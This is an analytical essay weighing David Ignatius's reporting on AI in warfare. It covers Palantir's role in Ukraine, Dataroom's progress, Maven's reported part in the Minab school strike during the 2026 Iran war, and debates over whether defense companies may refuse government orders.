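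Since then the industry has spent more on influence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* found that defense lobbying by nine AI companies with Pentagon business grew from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. The older contractors still spend far more. The AI companies have also pressed for a faster contract, the "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from many of the usual rules on competition and disputes. In 2023 Palantir's Shyam Sankar told a Senate subcommittee that the Pentagon should become more comfortable using these agreements. Their number rose from about 1,700 in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion.

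Start-ups have a fair case for such agreements, because a small company may run out of money while it waits for an ordinary contract. But Kendall, who encouraged some of these agreements when he ran Pentagon purchasing, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they carried a risk of corruption and that a badly written one made it very hard to hold a contractor to account. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many it had. Outsiders cannot look them up in the database normally used to check federal spending, so the public has less information about the companies whose influence worries the critics.

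Karp's financial interest in the threat he describes does not refute his argument, but his description needs support from people who have nothing to sell. He disclosed the interest in the Times essay, where he wrote that Palantir's software helps with target selection and that the company's interests and America's were "fundamentally aligned." He supported the claim of alignment by saying that Palantir never had to pull out of Russia because it had never done business there. That is some evidence, since the company presumably gave up sales. A harder test would be a case in which the country was better off buying less from Palantir, or buying from a competitor, but Karp gave no such example.

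### Who may refuse

Luckey, Anduril's founder, responded to the fear of corporate power by telling the New York Post that elected government should decide how the military uses its weapons and whom companies may sell to (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). In his view, a defense company that went beyond the law and picked its own customers would be choosing a "corporatocracy" over democracy. He thought it "really, really dangerous" for Silicon Valley executives to have more power over foreign policy than the president.

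Luckey's rule is a good answer to the problem Musk posed. It would prevent Musk from cutting off Ukraine because he had grown tired of the war. Ukraine would still depend on a foreign supplier, but the decision would rest with a government that American voters can replace.

The rule helps much less if authoritarians win an election, because a company that follows every elected government will follow that one too, at least until a court or legislature steps in. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the opposite view from Luckey and said his company could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's demands. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for companies from hostile countries, and Amodei said he would sue. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and about 100 from OpenAI signed a letter supporting the same two limits.

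Ignatius's fear of a private war is therefore a reason to want companies that do as the government tells them, while his fear of an authoritarian government is a reason to want companies that sometimes refuse. But a company free to refuse an abusive order is also free to refuse a proper one, and the public may not agree on which orders are abusive.

Luckey probably overstated how much power a refusal gives a company when the government has other suppliers. OpenAI and xAI both reached agreements with the Pentagon around the time Anthropic's talks broke down, so Amodei did not set American policy by refusing. He would have come much closer to doing so if Anthropic had been the only company able to do the work. Governments can reduce that risk by keeping several suppliers and ensuring that government data can be moved between them. Both steps would also ease the dependence that Bienvenue and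 colleagues describe.

### Karp's politics

If the West's advantage depends on chief executives' values, then Karp's values matter, and he has described his politics differently over the years. In 2019 he still told his biographer, Michael Steinberger, that he was a progressive, according to Axios' *How Palantir's Alex Karp went full MAGA*. Steinberger wrote that the Hamas attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, and the protests that followed led Karp to break with the Democrats. Karp said he did so because they would do nothing about immigration or Iran and would not talk about antisemitism. By November 2025 he was calling Palantir the first "completely anti-woke" company, according to Paoli's *Palantir CEO celebrates 'anti-woke' playbook and 'cultus' winning strategy* (2025).

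A year later, after Democrats had won the midterm elections, Karp told Politico, "I've been a Democrat my whole life." Political Wire's *The Tech Right Pivots Left* (2026) quotes him as adding that all of Palantir's products were "essentially progressive." Tangermann (2026), in *Tech CEOs Bow Down to Their Democratic Overlords*, took this as an attempt to avoid scrutiny from the new Congress. The timing fits that reading, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*, had already noted in April that Karp called himself a Democrat, though one who would disown the party if its progressive wing took over.

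Some critics think Karp's politics never changed. Dardari (2026) argued in *Alex Karp Is Not Your Friend* that he was never on the left and had only become more comfortable showing his real views. It is hard to see what evidence could settle this, since his public statements fit a sincere change of mind, a long-held view he had kept quiet, and a businessman's sense of who is in power.

Karp's party would not settle whether he meets Ignatius's condition, since a supporter of either party can respect or disregard elections, courts and limits on surveillance. The 22 points are somewhat more relevant, because they reject "a vacant and hollow pluralism" and describe some cultures as "regressive and harmful." Critics called them evidence of "techno-fascism," according to DW's *Palantir* (2026). That charge goes further than the text, which praises "free and democratic societies" and does not propose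 restricting voting or the courts. But a reader could reasonably worry about how a company with those views on culture would treat minorities whose data it handles.

Palantir's conduct is better evidence than either. In 2025 it won a $30 million contract, without competitive bidding, to build ImmigrationOS, an AI platform the government uses to identify noncitizens and track deportations. The work passes Luckey's test, because an elected government ordered it. Thirteen former employees criticized the company's work for the Trump administration in an open letter that year. Hilden (2026) reported in *Eyes roll as 'anti-woke' CEO 'backpedals' on Trump to declare himself Dem* that Karp now says Trump's approach to immigration "kinda went too far." If he believes that, it matters whether Palantir turned down or limited any of the work. Congress may ask about this, and Palantir has hired Jon Tester,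 a former Democratic senator, to advise it before any investigation begins.

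## How well his confidence has held up, and how critical he was

Ignatius's hopes for Palantir depended on both its software and its executives' values, and by the end of 2026 two wars had tested the software. In Ukraine, it is still hard to separate Palantir's contribution from that of everything else the army used. In Iran, the United States relied on the company's platform from the first day and struck targets very quickly, but it also hit a school.

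### Palantir's share of the work in Ukraine

Karp himself made the boldest claim for the software, saying it was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine," according to Bergengruen (2024) in *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab*, a TIME cover story. In Kyiv, a Palantir engineer showed her how a few clicks could search battlefield data that would once have taken hundreds of people to analyze. More than half a dozen Ukrainian agencies were using the company's products, some of them to plan mine clearance or keep schools open. This is good evidence of wide use, but Bergengruen gave no count of strikes to support Karp's claim about targeting.

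She also quoted a prominent doubter, Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer. He told a defense conference that "the tech bros aren't helping us too much" and predicted that they would try to take the credit anyway. LaPlante's job included getting shells and missiles made, so he had his own reasons to stress their importance. But he knew what the United States was sending to Ukraine, and he wasn't selling software.

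Later accounts add less new evidence than they seem to. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes Palantir's software giving commanders a fuller picture of the front in near real time, but its account of the military use relies on TIME's 2024 reporting. Its description of Gotham, another Palantir product, as an "AI-powered kill chain" comes from Palantir's website.

More recent evidence covers the software Ukraine built for itself. A system trained on the country's Avengers data analyzes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*. The 70 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the missed targets were counted. Still, Ukraine has a large detection system of its own, so Palantir can't take credit for every target that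 software finds.

By July 2026 Ukraine was also trying to replace Palantir in planning. In *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack*, Amir (2026) reported on an in-house system meant to cut battle planning to minutes, and described planning as the one layer Palantir still owned. If he is right, the company's role was important enough for Ukraine to want a substitute, but much narrower than Karp's claim suggests.

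Even a good measure of targeting would not show how much the software changed the war. If a gun crew has 20 shells a day and already knows of 30 targets, software that finds 60 won't let the crew fire more shells, though it may help them choose better targets. A fair test would compare similar units with and without the software, and none of these accounts includes such a comparison.

The headline of Ignatius's December 19, 2022, column, that an algorithm had "tipped the balance," goes further than the evidence supports. In January 2026 he described the ground war as a stalemate. Data fusion may well have helped Ukraine avoid defeat, which would be a large achievement. But editors often write headlines, and his argument in the column may have been more careful.

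### Dataroom after July

Ignatius's forecast about Dataroom, a "framework" for nationwide autonomous air defense by July 20, 2026, is easier to check because he gave it a date.

By June 11, more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. The ministry also said that new interceptor drones were already finding and destroying Shaheds autonomously, and that one developer in the Brave1 program had automated 95 percent of the interception process. These claims are the best support for Ignatius's optimism, since he had written about such machines five months earlier. But the ministry did not say that the developer had used Dataroom, and much of the software in interceptors already flying by June may have come from earlier work.

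By late November, the more than 130 companies on the platform had developed over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets, the computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение reported in *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* (2026). That is about eight models per company, so many are probably trials or successive versions of the same program. Neither update includes the number of models that went into working interceptors or the share of Shaheds they stopped.

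Ignatius was right that Dataroom would grow quickly and that autonomous interception was close. If "framework" meant a shared place to train the software, Ukraine had one by July. If it meant a working national network, neither update describes one. Neither update supports his larger hope that the system could make Ukraine's cities safe.

Ukraine now plans to merge Dataroom with Avengers Labs, the ministry's training platform. The team behind Delta, Ukraine's own battle-management system, built Avengers Labs around five million labeled battlefield frames, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Britain and Denmark have begun working with Avengers Labs and can train models there without taking the data away. The merger would give developers more examples to learn from, and might also give Ukraine more leverage over Palantir.

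EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026) found that the official announcements about the agreement with Palantir do not specify who owns the datasets, whether the company may keep them or use them elsewhere, or what it earns. Palantir wrote in 2020 that it does not reuse clients' data for its own purposes, but that was a general statement made years before this agreement. Valerii Markus, a Ukrainian serviceman, asked on Facebook what Ukraine gets in return for its combat data. Ignatius did not raise the question in his January column.

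### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System helped them strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, including the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The total passed 13,000 within 38 days, or more than 340 a day.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, explains how the companies' products fitted together. Maven drew on hundreds of intelligence sources and had Anthropic's Claude inside it as an extra layer of reasoning, while Anduril's Lattice combined data from sensors. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign as head of Central Command, said AI had helped compress work that used to take hours or days into seconds.

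The same tools protected American aircrews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that intelligence about threats had once taken 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit and now took two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 480 miles an hour covers 160 miles in 20 minutes, so a crew could once have passed a missile battery before the warning came. Conley is a customer describing his own operation, but his account fits Ignatius's 2021 argument that such technology could keep American troops safer.

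The pace also left less time for checking. One thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, or about 14 minutes per target if ten teams shared the work around the clock. Staff may have prepared and reviewed many of the opening targets weeks in advance, with more time for each, but those reviews would be unreliable if the sites had changed since.

### The school in Minab

A strike on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, while the Arms Control Association says more than 170 died. American officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible. As of November 26 the Pentagon had not released its own findings, so the explanations below rest on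 leaks and unnamed sources.

According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators traced the strike to a missed note and unconnected computer systems. The military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. An analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but the warning never reached the people choosing targets.

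Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed the people who reviewed the target using outdated information. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information pointed to a school. A reviewer who compared old and new images could have seen the change. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

Other reports give the software a larger role. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, the retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly blamed a combination of old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System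 for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported all three causes, but its headline mentions only the AI system.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Most of these accounts could be true together. For example, a database might list a school as a naval building, the software might rank the building as a target because of that record, and a reviewer with little time might see nothing on the screen to contradict it. The program would then have done what its designers intended, and a human would have approved the strike, but the recommendation would still have made the old error look more credible.

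Palantir's denial may therefore be correct in a narrow sense. But the company sells data fusion, which is meant to bring a forgotten note to the person who needs it. If the note sat in a system that Maven could search, the product failed at its main purpose. If the Pentagon had never connected that system, it bears more of the blame. Investigators would need to know which databases Maven could reach, what the reviewers saw, and whether the screen showed the age of the record.

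Militaries made such mistakes long before they had AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed human error. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors. He thought the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results afterward.

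Lewis also said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so companies don't supply them. In November 2026, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* described the company's new focus on protecting civilians and linked it to the challenge Palantir faced in a divided Washington. Palantir's motive matters less than whether the features work. A useful feature might block a strike until someone has looked at a recent image of the site.

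### Fast strikes and an unfinished war

Cooper said that the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. In July, according to sources cited by Axios, he told the White House that his list of targets was mostly exhausted. But O'Connor reported in late November that Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

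Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory." He argued that these systems help an army strike more targets but do not help it judge whether more strikes will bring success. His criticism applies more to the people who set the war's aims than to Palantir. Planners can measure targets hit per day much more easily than an enemy's willingness to give in, and software that increases the daily count may encourage leaders to focus on it too much.

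The latest of the Ignatius columns discussed here appeared less than six weeks before the war began, so none of them covers Maven's use in Iran or the strike on Minab. He may have written about both since.

His earlier warnings look better after the attack on Iran than his enthusiasm does. In 2022 he worried about algorithms working faster than people could follow. The reported reliance on Maven at Minab is close to what he feared, although a person apparently still made the final decision. He also warned in 2021 that keeping a country's own soldiers out of danger could make it easier to start a war. None of the evidence here shows that AI influenced the decision to attack Iran, so that warning remains plausible but untested.

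### Access, sources and disclosure

Ignatius's reporting can be judged by who gave him access, whom he relied on, what he checked, which dangers he named and what he told readers about his own position. The assessment below is this reference's own. It leaves out his December 19, 2022 column because its contents are known here only through other writers.

| Report | Access | Main sources | Dangers named |
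|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatius, 2021 | Demonstrations by Shield AI and Anduril | People at the two companies | War becoming easier to start; rivals moving faster |
| Ignatius, December 2022, second half | A training camp in Britain | A British brigadier, Ukrainian officials, an unnamed technology executive | Suppliers cutting off service, private wars, authoritarian control, loss of human control |
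| Ignatius, January 2026 | A trip to Kyiv with Palantir's Louis Mosley | Mykhailo Fedorov, Andrii Hrytseniuk, unnamed Ukrainian officials | None from the AI itself |
| Bergengruen, 2024 | A trip into Ukraine with a Palantir employee, and a company demonstration | Palantir staff, more than a dozen Ukrainian officials, a Pentagon skeptic, outside researchers | Surveillance, spread of the tools to adversaries, companies beyond public control |

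His disclosures were good. He told readers in January 2026 that he had traveled with Mosley and that The Post had paid his share, as the text reposted by Low shows. He also disclosed his wife's work at BAE Systems, one of the contractors on DARPA's Squad X experiment.

Paying for the trip did not remove Palantir's influence on it, though, because a company can still shape a story by choosing when a reporter comes and whom he meets. Ignatius did not say who had arranged his interviews in Kyiv. He quoted only Fedorov, who was about to sign the agreement with Palantir, and Hrytseniuk, whose organization was the Ukrainian partner, and both wanted the project to look promising.

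A reader cannot tell whether the company of the unnamed executive who described Project Maven's monthly contest was competing in it. Ignatius could have disclosed any financial stake the executive had without identifying his source.

Ignatius did little to check performance independently. He gave no error rate for the Nova or Lattice, and he took Ukrainian officials' word for how well the Octopus worked. Even without access to secret data, he could have asked how many interceptors it took to bring down one Shahed, or told his readers that officials would not say.

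Bergengruen's article is the fairest comparison because she depended on much of the same access. A Palantir employee met her at the airport in Krakow, and they rode into Ukraine in armored cars. She interviewed Mosley and Fedorov too, and parts of her article are as admiring as anything Ignatius wrote. But she also reported that LaPlante dismissed the technology and that Amnesty International accused Palantir of trying to "deflect and minimize" its responsibility for human rights. Rita Konaev of Georgetown University asked her what would happen when companies' goals stopped matching those of the United States.

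She also explained that Palantir, which gave Ukraine its software for free, gained a chance to improve its reputation and show off its products. Shortly before her article appeared, Israel's Defense Ministry had made a deal with Palantir for help with its war. In his January column, Ignatius presents the company as Ukraine's helper and does not discuss what it stood to gain.

She had more room than Ignatius, because a magazine cover story is several times as long as a newspaper column. That excuses him for leaving out the mine clearance and the school dashboards, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving out every skeptic, since LaPlante's objection takes up only two sentences.

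### Admirer or early witness

A critic could fairly call Ignatius an admirer who depended on the people he covered. Most of his evidence about products came from the people selling or buying them, and in January 2026 he relied on Ukrainian officials for his forecast about future air defenses. A columnist may take sides, but because Ignatius wanted the Pentagon to buy more of this technology, he had more reason to ask whether it worked.

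The case in his favor is also substantial. He described Maven's competing models in 2022, when very little about the program was public. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says many of the people involved were "remarkably tight-lipped" until recently. A reporter who refused company access would probably have learned much less. He also included his worries about private power, surveillance and automated decisions in the same article as his praise, more than three years before Minab.

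Those worries were mostly about what others, such as Musk, a future authoritarian government or a reckless entrepreneur, might do with the technology. He wrote less about the risk that a well-meaning officer would trust a wrong answer, which is closer to what seems to have happened at Minab. Ignatius was seriously critical of where AI warfare might lead but lenient about the products he described. The January 2026 column is the weakest of those discussed here, because he made his most ambitious forecast in it and quoted nobody who doubted it.
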